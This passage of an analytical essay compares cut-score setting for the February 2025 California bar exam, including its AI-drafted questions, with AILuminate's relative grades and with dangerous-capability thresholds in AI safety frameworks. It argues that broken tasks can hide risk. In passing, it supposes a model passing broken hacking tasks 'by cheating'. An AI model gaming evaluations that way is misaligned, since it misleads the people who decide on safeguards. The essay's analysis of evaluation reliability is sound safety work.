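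After the exam, ACS looked for questions with suspicious results and removed 17 with negative discrimination, including one that a technical fault had hidden from nearly everyone. It removed eight more to reach the planned 175 scored questions, then another four because of the expert's legal concerns. The remaining 171 questions were slightly more reliable than the full 200 (0.89 against 0.87).

| Source of questions | On the exam | With statistical problems | Removed from scoring |
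|---|---|---|---|
| ACS, using ChatGPT | 29 | 13 (45%) | 6 (21%) |
| Kaplan | 117 | 19 (16%) | 17 (15%) |
| First-year exam | 54 | 8 (15%) | 6 (11%) |

The AI-drafted questions did worse, even though 11 of the 29 were chosen for the exam because they had done well in a trial. The topic may explain part of the difference, since 14 of the 29 were on criminal law. ACS also judged questions it had written. The auditor criticised this as an apparent conflict of interest, though ACS judged its own questions most harshly.

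The State Bar still scored 19 of the 40 questions with statistical problems, mostly to keep all the legal topics covered. It argued that a very hard question does no harm, because the panel that recommends the pass mark won't expect a minimally competent lawyer to answer it correctly. This argument holds if the panel notices how hard the question is. If the panel misses misleading wording, it may rate the question as easy and recommend a pass mark that is too high.

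The panel's experts judged the questions one by one, as in the Angoff method, though the petition doesn't name the method they used. They expected a minimally competent lawyer to answer 133 of the 175 questions correctly. When ACS removed the last four questions, the expected score fell to 129 of 171. A second panel, with mostly the same members, recommended a pass mark for the written part.

| Who proposed the pass mark | Multiple choice (out of 171) | Written (out of 700) | Total |
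|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panels | 129 | 518 | 647 |
| Psychometrician | 120 | 440 | 560 |
| Committee of Bar Examiners | 114 | 420 | 534 |

The panel's pass mark for the written section was unrealistic, since only 1.8 percent of candidates would have reached it, so the psychometrician relied on pass rates from earlier February exams. The committee lowered the total pass mark by another 26 points because of the technical failures. It lowered the mark for everyone because it had found no reliable way to tell which candidates the failures had affected most. The lower pass mark was therefore not compensation for the AI-drafted questions.

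The court adopted a pass mark of 534 and ordered a return to the national multiple-choice questions for the July exam, according to the State Bar of California's notice to candidates. The Daily Journal reports that the court noted the State Bar's assurance that the exam had enough reliable questions, but remained concerned about how the questions were written, including the undisclosed use of AI.

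The State Bar of California's *State Bar Announces February 2025 Bar Exam Results* reported a 55.9 percent pass rate for the general exam, the highest spring rate since 1965. According to the California State Auditor, later changes to the written scores raised the overall rate to 65.3 percent, and it would have been an estimated 36 percent without any remedies. The auditor's figures apparently include experienced lawyers who took only the written part, so they aren't directly comparable with the 55.9 percent. The State Bar of California (2026) accepted the auditor's recommendations but disagreed with some findings, which it declined to discuss while suing the company that ran the platform.

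Removing the last four questions lowered the panel's multiple-choice pass mark by 4 points, and the psychometrician and the committee lowered it by another 15. The State Bar gave the reason for each reduction, so a critic can accept the correction for bad questions and still object to the allowance for crashes. It also proposed the lower mark for this exam only, so that an emergency allowance wouldn't become the standard for later candidates.

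### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate bases its grades on comparisons between models, not on a panel's estimates of how a barely acceptable chatbot would respond to each prompt. MLCommons builds the reference by combining the results of the two safest openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

| Grade | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference |
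| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all responses |

After a correction, the middle boundaries adjust without a new panel, as long as MLCommons also rescores the reference. Suppose the reference gave 240 unsafe responses and a system gave 125, which earns "Good". Reviewers then remove faulty prompts that account for 30 of the reference's unsafe responses and 15 of the system's. The corrected counts are 210 and 110, a ratio of 0.52, so the grade is still "Good". If MLCommons compared the system's 110 with the reference's old 240, the ratio would be 0.46 and the system would wrongly rise to "Very Good".

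Grades for single hazards are more sensitive to bad prompts. If a hazard has 1,000 prompts and the reference gives 20 unsafe responses, a system must give nine or fewer to be graded "Very Good", so a few bad prompts can change its grade.

A relative grade also can't show that a system is safe enough. MLCommons describes "Good" as competitive with the current state of the art, and warns that a good result shows only that the test found no critical weakness. If the reference models improved, an unchanged chatbot could drop a grade.

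### Alarm thresholds and unsolvable items

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out when a model needs stronger safeguards. Test scores are usually only part of the evidence. For example, OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests for a single risk level under its Preparedness Framework. METR also considered evidence other than its own time-horizon measurements when it judged GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

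Relying on expert judgement as well as benchmark scores makes it less likely that one faulty score will determine whether a model is released. But it can also hide a faulty score's influence. If six experts discussed a model after seeing that it had scored 70 percent, their agreement that it isn't dangerous may be based largely on that score.

In the worst case, broken tasks make a safety threshold impossible to reach legitimately. Suppose a company will add safeguards once a model completes 80 percent of a set of hacking tasks, but 30 percent of the tasks are broken and have no valid solution. A model that completes every valid task scores only 70 percent, so even a very dangerous model won't trigger the safeguards unless it passes enough of the broken tasks by luck or by cheating.

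If a share u of the tasks is unsolvable, the highest honest score is 1 − u. To reach a threshold T, a model has to complete a share T/(1 − u) of the valid tasks.

| Unsolvable tasks | Highest possible score | Valid tasks a model must complete to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | 89% |
| 20% | 80% | 100% |
| 30% | 70% | Impossible |

At 10 percent, the alarm still goes off, but later than the company intended. This may be the more likely failure in practice, because if every strong model stopped at 70 percent and failed the same tasks, people would eventually wonder why.

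The share of broken tasks alone doesn't determine the highest possible score, because some broken tasks accept wrong solutions. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro was broken, yet the best models had reached 80.3 percent. Reviewers have to check whether each broken task rejects correct solutions or accepts wrong ones.

### Is there a barely dangerous model?

To recalculate a cut score with Angoff's method, experts must estimate how likely a barely qualified candidate is to answer each item correctly, and AI safety probably has no equivalent of that candidate. A senior nurse who has supervised many new nurses can picture one who is just good enough, but nobody has comparable experience of models that are just able to help with a biological attack. Models also have uneven abilities. One may finish a task that takes a specialist all day and then fail at something the specialist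 finds trivial, so experts can't easily guess which items a barely dangerous model would pass.

The idea is even less clear for refusal. A chatbot that refuses 98 percent of harmful requests might be acceptable if the other 2 percent concern padlocks, and unacceptable if they concern nerve gas. Adding up estimates gives both kinds of failure the same weight. How much harm to tolerate is also a policy question, and experts on chatbots have no special authority to answer it.

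I think the objection is right about Angoff's method, but it overstates how secure the method is for people.

California's experts knew many new lawyers, yet they recommended a pass mark for the written section that about 98 percent of candidates would have missed. The psychometrician could fall back on results from earlier exams. A company testing for dangerous capabilities has much less history to use, and the most informative evidence would come from actual harm, which the company hopes never happens.

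One option is to set the safety threshold at the score of human experts, whom the company tests on the same tasks under similar conditions. This handles unsolvable tasks well because the experts fail them too. If 30 percent of all tasks are unsolvable and experts complete 80 percent of the valid ones, the threshold is 56 percent. A model that completes every valid task scores 70 percent and crosses that threshold, but it would not reach a fixed threshold of 80 percent.

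An expert-level test score may still be the wrong safety threshold. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, every model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* scored higher than the experts, but answering questions about laboratory work is not the same as doing it. A model that scores well below experts could also be dangerous if it helps a novice past the one step that would have stopped him. Comparing novices who have the model's help with novices who don't would test this danger more directly, but it would cost much more.

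Another approach is to compare the new model with older ones, as AILuminate does. If an earlier model has been widely used without serious harm, a new model with similar results probably needs no stronger safeguards. This resembles the contrasting groups method, but it relies on experience with released models instead of supervisors' opinions. Its weakness is that small increases can accumulate. If the company allows each model to score up to 5 points more than the last, five releases that each gain 4 points will raise the score by 20 points without triggering an alarm. Comparing every new model with the same reference model prevents this.

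Human baselines seem better suited to tests of dangerous capabilities, and reference models to tests of refusal, where there is no useful human score. Neither shows how much risk is acceptable, but the company can recalculate both when items change.

### Rechecking a past release

When a test used in a past release decision turns out to be faulty, the developer should correct the score and the threshold together. In the hypothetical break-in test, removing the five tasks with dead servers raises the released model's score from 72 to 80 percent (36 of 45), above the company's 75 percent threshold. Whether the model should have been flagged depends on how the company chose that threshold.

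| Origin of the 75% threshold | Corrected threshold | Model's 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' view of how many working tasks would be too many | 75% | Above |
| Human testers' average on all 50 tasks (37.5) | 37.5 of 45 = 83% | Below |

If nobody recorded where the threshold came from, the company should use the lower of the two until it has a better one. It should not choose between them after seeing which one would allow the release.

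If the corrected score is above the threshold, the company needs to respond to the risk the model poses now. A certifier may reasonably let a nurse keep her licence when a correction puts her just below the pass mark, since the error wasn't hers and she may have practised well for years. But a released model that can break into servers is a risk regardless of who made the error. The company can add the missing security or restrict access while it repairs the five tasks and reruns them on the same version of the model.

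The developer should also review a corrected score just below the threshold. With 45 tasks, a score of 70 percent has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is weak evidence that the model's true score is below 75 percent. The developer should check which tasks it removed, too. If all five dead servers were in tasks on industrial control systems, the corrected score provides little evidence about that danger, and the developer needs new tasks before it can rely on the result.

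The company then has to review the other evidence for the release. Experts who saw the old score before giving their opinions should reconsider them, preferably with someone who never saw the score. Later models may need rechecking too. If the company released a successor because it was "no more capable than the previous model", that decision also relied on the old score, even if the successor never took the faulty test.

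Corrections can also lower a dangerous-capability score, for instance when reviewers find passwords in the task descriptions. A company may then want to remove safeguards it no longer seems to need. It should ask for the same evidence it would before adding them, including a review of the tasks the model failed, because some of those may be broken too.
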